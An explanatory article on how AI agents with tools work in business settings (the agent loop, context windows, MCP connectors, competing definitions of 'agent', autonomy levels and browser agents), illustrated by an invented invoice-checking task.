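# AI agents for business tasks: what counts as an agent, and how companies use agents that browse the web and read files

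## How a language model with tools carries out a task

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, such as a web browser or a program that opens files. Writers disagree about what separates agents from simpler software. In *Agentic AI*, an overview for the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) compared the definitions of French and European institutions and found that what they now call an agent has a language model at its core, even where the wording doesn't specify one. A chatbot built on a language model replies in text, while an agent built on the same model can also look things up in a company's systems and change those systems. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) particularly emphasize this ability to make changes in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*.

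In an invented example, a company keeps 40 invoices from one supplier, Norfield, as PDF files in a shared folder. Norfield also lists them on its web portal for customers. Someone in the company's accounts department asks an agent to check the files against the portal and draft a list of discrepancies.

### The model asks, other software acts

A language model takes in text, and usually images, and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing which token is likely to come next. It cannot open a PDF or load a web page itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

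The model uses a tool by producing a tool call, a structured request that surrounding software carries out. The developer first gives the model a description of each tool. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, this description includes a name, an explanation of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so it relies on the description to choose one. OpenAI advises developers to check that an intern could use the tool correctly given only the description, and to offer fewer than about 20 tools at the start.

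The invoice agent has four: `list_files`, `read_file`, `search_portal` and `create_document`. (The third hides a good deal of page reading and clicking behind one name.) A call to it looks like this:

```
{"name": "search_portal",
 "arguments": {"invoice": "NF-2201", "date": "03/10/2026"}}
```

OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes tool calls conform to the schema, which prevents a missing field or a word where a number belongs. The model can still request the wrong invoice in a call that fits the schema.

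The company's own application usually executes the tool call. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers can execute it instead, and they may run several searches before the company's software receives anything. Running a tool in its own application gives the company more control, because its code receives every request before acting on it and can refuse.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) divides an agent into eight layers, one of which is the model. The other seven cover jobs such as assembling the model's input, exposing tools, checking permissions, limiting the number of steps and keeping records. Liu argues that a modest model in a good harness can be more dependable than a leading model in a poor one, and cites a demonstration from about 2023–2024 in which an iterative loop raised the score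 of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems. This is good evidence that the harness can matter a lot, but because the test used short coding exercises and a very old model, it is weak evidence of how much the harness matters for a current model matching invoices.

### The agent loop

The model and the harness take turns. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* places this cycle, the agent loop, at the heart of every AI agent. One pass through it is a step:

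1. The harness sends the model the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the history of earlier tool calls and results.
2. The model reads this and produces either one or more tool calls or a plain message.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness checks it against the permissions in force and runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the history and starts again from the top.
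5. A plain message without a tool call ends the loop.

If the invoice agent makes one call per step, the job takes 83 calls. Six of them show the pattern.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_files(folder="Norfield/October")` | 40 file names, NF-2201.pdf to NF-2240.pdf |
| 2 | `read_file(path="Norfield/October/NF-2201.pdf")` | Invoice NF-2201, 3 October 2026, total €1,840.00 |
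| 3 | `search_portal(invoice="NF-2201", date="03/10/2026")` | Error: "Invalid date. Use year-month-day, for example 2026-10-31." |
| 4 | `search_portal(invoice="NF-2201", date="2026-10-03")` | One record, total €1,840.00 |
| 36 | `search_portal(invoice="NF-2217", date="2026-10-14")` | One record, total €2,310.00 (the PDF, read at step 35, has €2,130.00) |
| 83 | `create_document(folder="Norfield/Drafts", name="October discrepancies", text=…)` | Saved |

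The call fails at step 3, and the agent recovers at step 4 without any special repair mechanism. The harness added the error message to the history like any other result, and the model took it into account in its next output. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, separates errors by how likely the model is to be able to fix them. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. A badly formatted date produces a tool execution error, which the software should pass to the model so that it can correct the input and retry. Recovery depends largely on how clearly the error message is written. If the message had been only "Error 400", the model would have had to guess what to correct.

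Errors are harder to catch when the tool doesn't report them. Suppose the portal had accepted 03/10/2026, interpreted it as 10 March and returned no matching invoice. The harness would have recorded a successful call, and NF-2201 might well have ended up on the list of discrepancies.

After step 83, the model writes a closing message saying that 38 invoices match, NF-2217 has a different total on the portal, NF-2231 is missing from the portal, and the draft is in the folder. The loop stops because this message contains no tool call. The stopping rule doesn't check whether the 38 invoices actually match. A closing message can also be a question to the user. OpenAI notes that for its coding agent Codex, the message marks the end of the turn, but the real output is often the files the agent has changed.

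A loop can also fail to stop, so every harness that Liu reviewed caps the number of steps. Anthropic's server-side loop also has a cap, and when the model reaches it, the response is marked as paused and the work is left unfinished. An invoice agent with a cap of 50 steps would stop around the 24th invoice, and the software around it would need to show the user that the work was incomplete.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, published an early form of this loop. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model of the time, three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. The model alternated between a thought (a line of reasoning in text), an action and an observation. In their notation the context at step *t* is

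*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the full sequence of observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and the next action depends on that context. A thought counts as an action as well, but it has no effect on the outside world and so brings back no observation. It only adds text for later steps to draw on.

ReAct's scores in 2022 were mixed. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower than the model without tools, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are out of date, but the failures are still informative. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed HotpotQA runs and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, including a tendency to repeat the same thought and action. Another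 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, the same problem as in the example of the misread date.

### The context window and memory

The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the harness sends it the history again at each step. All of that history has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls this the model's "working memory". Tool descriptions, instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own output all take up room in the window.

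The context window has ample room for 40 invoices. Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, have windows of 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, or about 400 tokens a page. At that rate, 40 one-page invoices would take up about 16,000 tokens. If the portal's responses add as many again, the full history would be about 32,000 tokens.

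The harness resends the history each time it calls the model. With one call per step, it makes 84 requests, each carrying an average of 16,000 tokens of history, so the model processes some 1.3 million tokens to get through 80 pages of material. Liu cites figures from Manus, a company that sells agents, showing that its agents take in roughly 100 times as many tokens as they produce. Manus keeps its costs down by leaving the early part of the input unchanged, because the model provider can then reuse earlier computation at about a tenth of the price.

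A second problem with longer tasks is that the model's accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, well before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it partly to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. It also attributes it partly to training data, which contains more short texts than long ones. A larger window can hold more tokens but doesn't prevent context rot.

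Harnesses have several ways to keep the history short. They can cut an oversized result down to a preview and save the full version to disk, where the agent can read parts of it later. They can also delete old tool results, or have a model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which is known as compaction. Compaction can lose a detail that looks unimportant when the model writes the summary but turns out to matter 50 steps later. For example, if the summary records only that the first 20 invoices were "checked", the agent has to reopen the files to compare their totals with anything.

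Writing results down outside the context window is safer. The invoice agent could add a line to a notes file after each comparison and read the file back before drafting the list. Memory in agent products is mostly text that software stores and later puts back into the model's input. This text can remain after the task ends, so a note that Norfield's portal requires dates as year-month-day would prevent an error next month. False notes would also remain, and Liu counts tampering with such files among the risks of agents.

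### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

The agent still needs access to the shared folder and the portal. A connector is software that gives an agent access to a particular application or data store. Without a common standard, each agent developer would have to build its own connector for each application.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard meant to remove that duplication. Anthropic created it and, according to the company's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Darous calls it the dominant standard across most uses of agents. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure counts downloads by programmers and their machines, so it is a poor measure of how many companies have an agent doing useful work.

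The standard's technical description, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), defines a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the user works with the agent. A server is a connector that offers tools, and each client inside the host communicates with one server. At the host's request, the file store's server returns a list of its tools with names, descriptions and schemas, which the host can pass to the model. The model's tool call goes back through the host and client to the server. If Norfield offers no server for its portal, the agent has to use the portal's web pages as a person would.

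Servers do not receive the whole conversation. The portal's server gets an invoice number and a date, and the contents of the other 39 files stay with the host. However, the model writes the arguments of each tool call and could put confidential material into them. The specification therefore advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before sending them. It also advises that a person should always be able to deny a call. Both are recommendations, so an application can comply with the standard without following either.

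The July 2026 version lets a server ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. A company can use this as an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting.

### A second agent

An agent can also hand part of its work to other agents. For example, a lead agent might give four sub-agents ten invoices each. Each sub-agent starts with a clean context window, works through its own files and returns a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. The work goes faster and the lead agent's history stays short. Anthropic reports a substantial improvement over single agents on complex research tasks, but it is a vendor describing its own system, and research has little in common with matching invoices.

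The lead agent sees only the sub-agents' summaries, so if a sub-agent misreads a total, the page that would reveal the mistake never enters the lead agent's context window. Anthropic acknowledges that users also find the work of parallel sub-agents harder to follow and steer than a single thread of actions.

The invoice job takes 32,000 tokens, so it hardly needs a second agent. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a simpler way to handle dozens of near-identical lookups, in which the model writes a short program that makes the calls. If a tool connected through MCP requires approval, the program can pause until a person approves.

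### Where the invoice agent reads and where it changes something

In steps 1 to 82, the agent reads without changing any invoices or records. It lists a folder, opens 40 files and queries the portal 41 times, including the failed attempt. It makes its only change in step 83, when it creates a new document in the company's drafts folder. If it also kept a notes file, it would make further small changes, but in a place nobody else needs to use.

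Harnesses can treat calls that read data differently from calls that change it. Read calls can safely run in parallel, but Liu advises against running changes that way because the outcome may depend on which finishes first. Harnesses also need to avoid repeating changes. If the connection drops just after step 83 and the harness retries the step, the company gets two copies of a draft. If the step were a payment, the company would pay twice. Anthropic's products let users set each action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked, so the accounts department could allow the first three tools and require approval for `create_document`.

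This sorting works because each of the four tools does one thing. It would be less reliable with a general browser tool, because pressing "Search" on Norfield's portal and pressing "Dispute this invoice" are both clicks, and the harness cannot tell them apart by the tool's name. Labels from the tool's maker are of limited help, because the MCP specification requires applications to distrust a server's notes about how its tools behave unless they trust the server. If the accounts department later asks the agent to email the list to Norfield, the email is a change outside the company that nobody can reverse by deleting a file.

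## What counts as an agent

The invoice agent meets nearly every definition of an AI agent in current use. It has a goal, the model chooses each tool call, and the job ends with a new document in the company's files. Disagreements begin with simpler products that vendors sell under the same name. Suppose the accounts department also uses these four systems:

- A chatbot. An employee pastes in the text of an invoice and asks for a summary. The model has no tools and replies with a paragraph.
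- A form-filling robot. Every night a script copies totals from a spreadsheet into the same fields on Norfield's portal. It contains no AI model.
- An email workflow, meaning a process whose steps people fix in advance. When a supplier writes, a model sorts the email into one of three categories and drafts a reply, and the software saves the draft.
- A browser agent, which works by reading and operating web pages. An employee tells it to get the total on invoice NF-2217 corrected, and it works out which pages to open and which buttons to press.

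### Definitions before and after language models

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, date the term's use in computer science to the 1970s and note that researchers have used it in disparate ways ever since. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, already feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term. They separated a weak notion of an agent from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

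- autonomy: it works without people's direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal

Under the stronger notion, researchers also describe or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. These concepts can describe almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat an example from the computer scientist Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to. The description is consistent but adds nothing, because everyone already has a simpler mechanical explanation. It would also add nothing for the form-filling robot, whose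 script lists everything it will do, whereas nobody could write such a list for the browser agent before it starts.

Writing for OpenAI in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, defined agentic AI systems as those that can take actions which consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. They saw "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They proposed to speak of a system's degree of "agenticness", which has four components:

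- goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve
- environmental complexity: how many domains, parties and tools the system can cope with, and over how long a time
- adaptability: how well it handles circumstances nobody planned for
- independent execution: how far it can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision

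A system can score high on one component and low on another. The form-filling robot runs every night without help, but if Norfield adds a field to the form, the robot may stop or type the total into the wrong box. Shavit and colleagues offer no formula for combining the components, so their scheme can show that the browser agent is more agentic than the robot, but not whether the email workflow is agentic enough to count as an agent.

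### Who decides the next step

In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, models and tools follow a path that developers wrote in code. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Schluntz and Zhang call both "agentic systems", so by their definitions a product built as a workflow is agentic but is not an agent.

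The email system is a workflow by this test. It combines two patterns that Schluntz and Zhang describe. In routing, a model classifies the input and the software chooses the next step based on that classification. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before. They recommend workflows for well-defined tasks because the results are more predictable and consistent. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more and their errors can compound. For many applications, Schluntz and Zhang think a single model call with some retrieved documents and examples is enough.

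Their distinction is not always clear. In one of their workflow patterns, orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a task into parts that nobody fixed beforehand and assigns them to other models. The central model decides enough that another engineer could reasonably call the result an agent. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a similar definition but draws the line in a different place. Under its definition, quoted in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025), an agent uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". In the email workflow, the model's choice of category determines which path the software follows, so the model decides a small part of the control flow. OpenAI's definition, which Lassiter and Bent set beside Anthropic's, is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This definition concerns the outcome and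 doesn't specify who planned the steps.

Anthropic later used a broader definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its study of how customers use its models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The definition applies whether the developer or the model sets the order of the steps. Anthropic chose it partly because it could measure agent activity defined this way. The company can see the individual tool calls that customers' systems make, but it knows little about how those systems are built and can't reliably group separate requests into sessions. If the email workflow has the model save each draft through a tool call, that call counts as agent activity, even if the developer lets the model make no other tool calls.

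### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which compares existing definitions. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account by PPC Land, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, which are typically actions, and most include autonomy. Many also mention influence on the environment, but some leave it out, even though some writers consider that influence the difference between an agent and a chatbot.

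The OECD distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI" in its summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. In August 2026, Darous found a similar distinction in several of the French and European definitions, which are in the rows below the OECD's.

| Body | "AI agent" | "Agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, uses tools as needed and adapts | Several coordinated agents that divide up complex work over long periods |
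| European Commission | An AI system that processes information from its environment and acts on that basis | Sometimes, a more sophisticated setup with several agents |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | A single system that can perform certain tasks autonomously | A system that coordinates several agents |
| AEPD (Spain's data protection authority) | An AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives | One or more agents with different reasoning patterns |
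| ICO (the UK's data protection authority) | Software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy | A language model or similar model that developers have joined to other tools |
| CIANum (a French advisory council on AI) | A program that uses AI models to make decisions or carry out actions | The same thing, and the term the council prefers |

Under the OECD's definition, the invoice agent working alone is an AI agent, and four sub-agents under a lead agent would probably be agentic AI. Under the ICO's definition, the invoice agent alone is agentic AI. Spain's definition also includes single agents, since it says "one or more". A vendor that advertises "agentic AI" could therefore mean a team of agents, one model with tools or, in Schluntz and Zhang's sense, a workflow.

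The term "conversational agent" adds to the confusion because, as Darous points out, people use it for everything from the simplest chatbot to systems that operate other companies' applications. Darous distinguishes agents from other systems by whether they can act and change the state of their environment, and quotes Inria, France's computing research institute, in support.

### Five levels of autonomy

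Almost every definition of an agent mentions autonomy, but few specify how much is enough. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model and tools at every level.

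- L1, the user as operator. The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request.
- L2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- L3, the user as consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take control.
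- L4, the user as approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for feedback. It contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when an action needs the user's consent.
- L5, the user as observer. The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read the activity log and has an emergency off-switch.

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to rate companies' own agents and traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation for cars belong to the same tradition.

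Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has less autonomy and more agency. The distinction is useful to companies because they can change an agent's permissions and approval rules without changing the model.

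One paper proposes measuring autonomy by running an agent alone first, then adding more user involvement in each round until the agent passes a set share of the tasks. This fits badly with the paper's own definition of autonomy, because the test measures how much help the agent needs. That depends heavily on the agent's capability, whereas a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every action.

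An agent's level of autonomy can also change after a company buys it. Anthropic's 2026 study treats autonomy as the result of the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees it. If an employee approves every request without reading it, an L4 agent works much like an L5 one.

One overall level also hides differences between an agent's actions. The browser agent might search Norfield's portal freely but ask before it submits a dispute. The OECD paper, as PPC Land reports it, has a four-level scale that handles this better, because a company can apply it separately to searching, drafting, sending and paying. At the four levels, the system only recommends an action, acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement.

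### The AI Agent Index's four tests

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to decide which products belonged in a public catalogue of agents. They declined to choose among the existing definitions and drew practical tests from them. A product has to pass all four:

1. Autonomy. It reaches at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale.
2. Goal complexity. It can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, working from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.
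3. Environmental interaction. It can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, meaning it can change things as well as read them.
4. Generality. It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The tests are easier to apply than the definitions behind them, though some of the thresholds are debatable. A minimum of three tool calls is low compared with the 83 in the invoice job. Staufer and colleagues also say L2 means performing most tasks independently, while Feng and colleagues describe it as close collaboration in which the user may still do much of the work.

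Besides passing these tests, a product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a valuation of at least $1 billion. The Index included 30 of the 95 candidates. It would exclude an agent built only for legal analysis, however autonomous, so a product's absence doesn't mean it failed the tests.

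Thirteen of the 30 products are enterprise platforms, which Staufer and colleagues describe as typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps. They assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure on each platform, but a company might buy one, build the email workflow on it and never run anything Schluntz and Zhang would call an agent.

### Where the verdicts differ

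A literal reading of the definitions gives these verdicts on the accounts department's four systems.

| Definition | Chatbot | Form-filling robot | Email workflow | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO's general wording, from Darous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | Low degree | Low degree | Low to middling | Highest of the four |
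| Schluntz and Zhang | No | No | No, a workflow | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 study | No | No | Yes, if the model makes tool calls | Yes |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues, four tests | No | No | No | Yes, if it can also do other tasks |

The ICO's general wording covers all four because even a script carries out a task, though with very little sophistication. Every other definition excludes the robot, and all of them include the browser agent, so they disagree mostly about the email workflow. Feng and colleagues count any software system that includes an AI model and takes actions in an environment, so the workflow qualifies because it saves a draft. Schluntz and Zhang exclude it because a developer fixed the path. For Wooldridge and Jennings, it depends on whether responding to each new email counts as taking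 the initiative, which is hard to settle.

Autonomy alone is a poor test of whether a system is an agent. If the workflow sent its replies without human approval, it would come close to L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, although the model still would not choose the next step.

The definitions divide differently over an agent that only reads files. Suppose it searches 400 contracts for a clause, chooses each document based on the last, and reports what it found. Schluntz and Zhang would call this an agent because the model directs the search. But it lacks the write access that the Index requires and the ability to change things that Darous and Yang and colleagues emphasise. It could still expose confidential contracts to the wrong employee, so if a company defined agents by write access, its rules for agents would not cover that risk.

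### A sharp line or a matter of degree

Lassiter and Bent argue that without shared criteria for what counts as an agent, researchers test very different systems under the same name, which makes the results hard to compare or reproduce. They also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users misjudged when they had to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". A clearer label might help, but users who know that a product is an agent still don't know whether it will stop before making a payment.

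Another advantage of Schluntz and Zhang's line is that an engineer can usually tell which side a system falls on by looking at how the software works. The line also matters for testing. The accounts department can try all three paths of the email workflow before launch, but it can't try every route a browser agent might take through a website.

The argument for treating agency as a matter of degree is that products vary and change. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sees a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. A developer can move a product through that zone by adding a tool or removing an approval gate, so any single threshold would separate nearly identical products. Lassiter and Bent complain about the lack of a standard, but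 they organise their own survey by five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

Degrees of agency describe the products better than a yes-or-no definition, but anyone writing a purchasing rule or compiling a catalogue still has to set a threshold. The Index combines the two approaches by setting minimum values on several scales. For office software, the most useful threshold is probably whether the model chooses the next step, because that determines whether anyone can list the system's possible actions in order beforehand. This threshold is a poor measure of danger, though, because a fixed workflow that pays invoices automatically can lose more money than an agent that can only save drafts.

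### How the definition changes adoption figures

The share of people counted as agent users depends on how a survey defines agents. In its developer survey, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, defined AI agents as autonomous software that can operate with little or no direct human intervention. According to PPC Land, about half of respondents used agents at work or planned to, 38% had no plans to, and the rest used AI only in copilot or autocomplete mode. Feng and colleagues would put copilots at L1, the lowest level of agent. Including them would have raised the total to about 62%. Excluding people who only planned to use agents would have lowered it.

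By coincidence, 62% is also the share of respondents in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey who said their organisations were "at least experimenting" with AI agents. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey, which covered 1,993 companies in June and July 2025. A small trial that ended after a month could qualify. Respondents may also have had different kinds of product in mind. The software developer Simon Willison suspects that when surveys ask large companies about their "agent strategy", many respondents think of replacements for human staff. He has no survey data for this, but it's a good reason to check how the questionnaire defines an agent before relying on the percentage.

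Studies of usage also differ in what they count. Anthropic's 2026 study counts tool calls, so the invoice job would count 83 times. A similar job in Perplexity's browser could count as one agentic query in Yang and colleagues' study, while McKinsey would count the whole company once, however many jobs it ran. Anthropic acknowledges that its method gives extra weight to work with many calls in a row. Yang and colleagues include tasks such as summarising research as well as sending emails and making purchases, so a count of only the queries that changed something would probably be lower.

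Estimates of how many agent products exist vary even more. Staufer and colleagues mention an online directory of over 600 "agentic" systems and products, while their own Index covers 30. The research firm Gartner estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). Gartner attributes the gap to "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand assistants and chatbots that lack significant agentic capabilities. The estimate depends on what Gartner considers significant, so it is better evidence that vendors often overuse the label than of the exact number of genuine vendors.

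### What to ask when a vendor says "agent"

Loose definitions make such rebranding easy. The technology news site VentureBeat, as *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* quotes it, described agents as "software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI". On a generous reading of "reason", that covers a chatbot summarising an invoice. A buyer can learn more from a few specific questions:

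- Who decides the next step, the model or the code? The buyer can ask for a demonstration on a test page, then move a button or make the first search fail. A script will probably stop or press the wrong thing, while an agent should look for another way through.
- What can the product read, and what can it change? A useful answer lists the tools and the accounts they use, and separates saving a draft from sending it.
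- Which actions wait for a person's approval, and who can switch that off? The answer should cover each type of action, because a single autonomy level can hide an unsupervised payment.
- Can an employee take over halfway through a task, or only pause it and send comments? This is the main practical difference between L2 and L3.
- Does the demonstration show what the company will receive? On a platform, the vendor may show the most capable agent that anyone could build, while the price covers only the tools for building one.
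- If the product is "agentic", does that mean several agents? If so, the buyer should ask what each one can access and which of them can start an action outside the company.

The buyer should also ask whether the job needs an agent. Norfield's emails fall into three categories and each gets a similar reply, so the accounts department would probably do better with the fixed workflow, even if the vendor's product really is an agent. Correcting NF-2217 is a stronger case for an agent, because nobody in the department knows in advance which pages of the portal it will require.

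## How an agent operates a website

The browser agent's job is to get the total on NF-2217 corrected. The PDF has €2,130.00 and the portal has €2,310.00, so somebody at Norfield probably swapped two digits. Norfield offers no connector for disputes, so the agent has to use the portal's web pages. At each step, the harness has to give the model some representation of the current page.

### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

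The code behind a web page is often too long and cluttered to give a model in full, so harnesses mostly give the model one of two shorter representations, and some give it both.

A screenshot is an image of the part of the page currently in view. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the page's elements, which browsers build for assistive software such as the screen readers that blind people use. Each entry has a role (heading, button, link), usually a name, and sometimes a state. A simplified tree for Norfield's dispute form might look like this:

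```
heading "Dispute invoice NF-2217"
text "Total on record: €2,310.00"
combobox "Reason" [e17]
textbox "Correct total" [e18]
button "Submit dispute" [disabled] [e21]
link "Rules for disputes" [e22]
```

The harness adds the labels in brackets from `e17` to `e22` so that the model can refer to a particular element.

The tree contains exact text, so the model doesn't have to tell a 3 from an 8 in small type. It can also include parts of the page that a person would have to scroll to. But its quality depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled things. An icon-only button may appear with no name, and a chart may appear as a single image with no content. The tree also leaves out most of the layout and colour, so if Norfield marks overdue invoices only in red, they look the same as the others.

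A screenshot shows the red text, the chart and the icon. It also shows when a cookie notice covers half the form, while the tree may still list the buttons underneath. The screenshot leaves out whatever is below the visible area, the options in a closed menu and the address behind a link. The model also has to work out positions from the image, and *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) found that browser agents fail more often on steps that need visual and spatial understanding.

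A screenshot of a given size takes up about the same number of tokens however crowded the page is, whereas the tree grows with the page. The tree for Norfield's dispute form might need a few hundred tokens, but the tree for a catalogue page with 2,000 links could need tens of thousands. A well-designed harness uses the tree for forms and text, and takes a screenshot when the tree is too long or doesn't show what is happening on the page.

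### From a click to a confirmed change

With the tree, the model outputs a command to click `e21`, and the harness finds that element. With a screenshot, the model outputs coordinates. If the harness halved the image's width and height before sending it, the harness has to convert a click at (420, 310) in the image to (840, 620) on the page. A small error in the model's estimate or the conversion can make the harness click a neighboring button.

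To type, the harness puts the cursor in a field and either sends the keys one at a time or sets the whole value at once. Setting the value is faster, but some pages react to individual key presses, for example by opening a list of matching addresses, and may ignore text that arrives without them. If the "Submit dispute" button on the dispute form is still disabled after the agent has filled in both fields, the page probably hasn't registered one of them.

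Many sites load more results only when the user scrolls to the bottom of a list, so neither the tree nor a screenshot can contain them before then. An agent that reads the first 20 invoices and stops might report that invoice NF-2231 is missing when it is further down the list.

The agent also has to wait for the page to update after each action. A harness can pause for a fixed time or wait for a particular change, such as a confirmation message. Fixed pauses waste time on fast pages and are too short for slow ones. If the harness captures the page too early, the model receives the old form, may treat the click as failed, and may file the dispute twice.

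The browser reports a click as successful once it has delivered the click to the page, even if Norfield's system has not accepted the dispute. To check, the agent can look for a reference number or reopen NF-2217 and see whether its status has changed. *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA* (Muralidharan, 2026) describes a similar cycle for Microsoft's tool, in which the agent inspects the page, selects an operation, performs it and verifies the result before continuing. Microsoft says this helps agents handle dialogs and pages that redraw themselves. After a redraw, `e21` may no longer refer to anything, so the agent has to read the page again before it clicks.

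A reference number shows that Norfield received a dispute, but not that the details in it are correct. The number would look the same if the agent had typed the wrong amount, such as €2,310.00, into "Correct total".

### Three routes into the portal

A company can run the agent in an employee's browser, where the employee is already logged in, or rent a browser that runs on a provider's servers. If the site offers an API (application programming interface), the agent can use it to request data or changes without loading a page.

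| | Employee's own browser | Managed cloud browser | Direct interface (API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | The employee's open session | A session on the provider's servers | A key or token that the site issues to the company's software |
| Reach | Potentially every site the employee is logged in to | Public sites, plus any private ones the company connects | Only the functions the site offers to that key |
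| Records | The site logs the employee; the agent's vendor may receive page contents | The provider can log the whole session | Both sides can log each call under the key |

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant and is an example of the first arrangement. According to a company blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), users' login details never leave their devices. However, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports, citing court documents, that the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next. So an employee could keep the portal password private and still send Perplexity a picture of every invoice the agent opens.

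This arrangement needs almost no setup, but it gives the agent a lot of access. The employee's browser may also be logged in to email, payroll and the bank, and unless the product restricts the agent to certain sites, a mistake or a malicious page could affect any of those accounts. Norfield's log also shows only one customer session, in which the employee's clicks and the agent's look much alike, so the company needs a separate log from the agent software to work out whether the employee or the agent filed the dispute.

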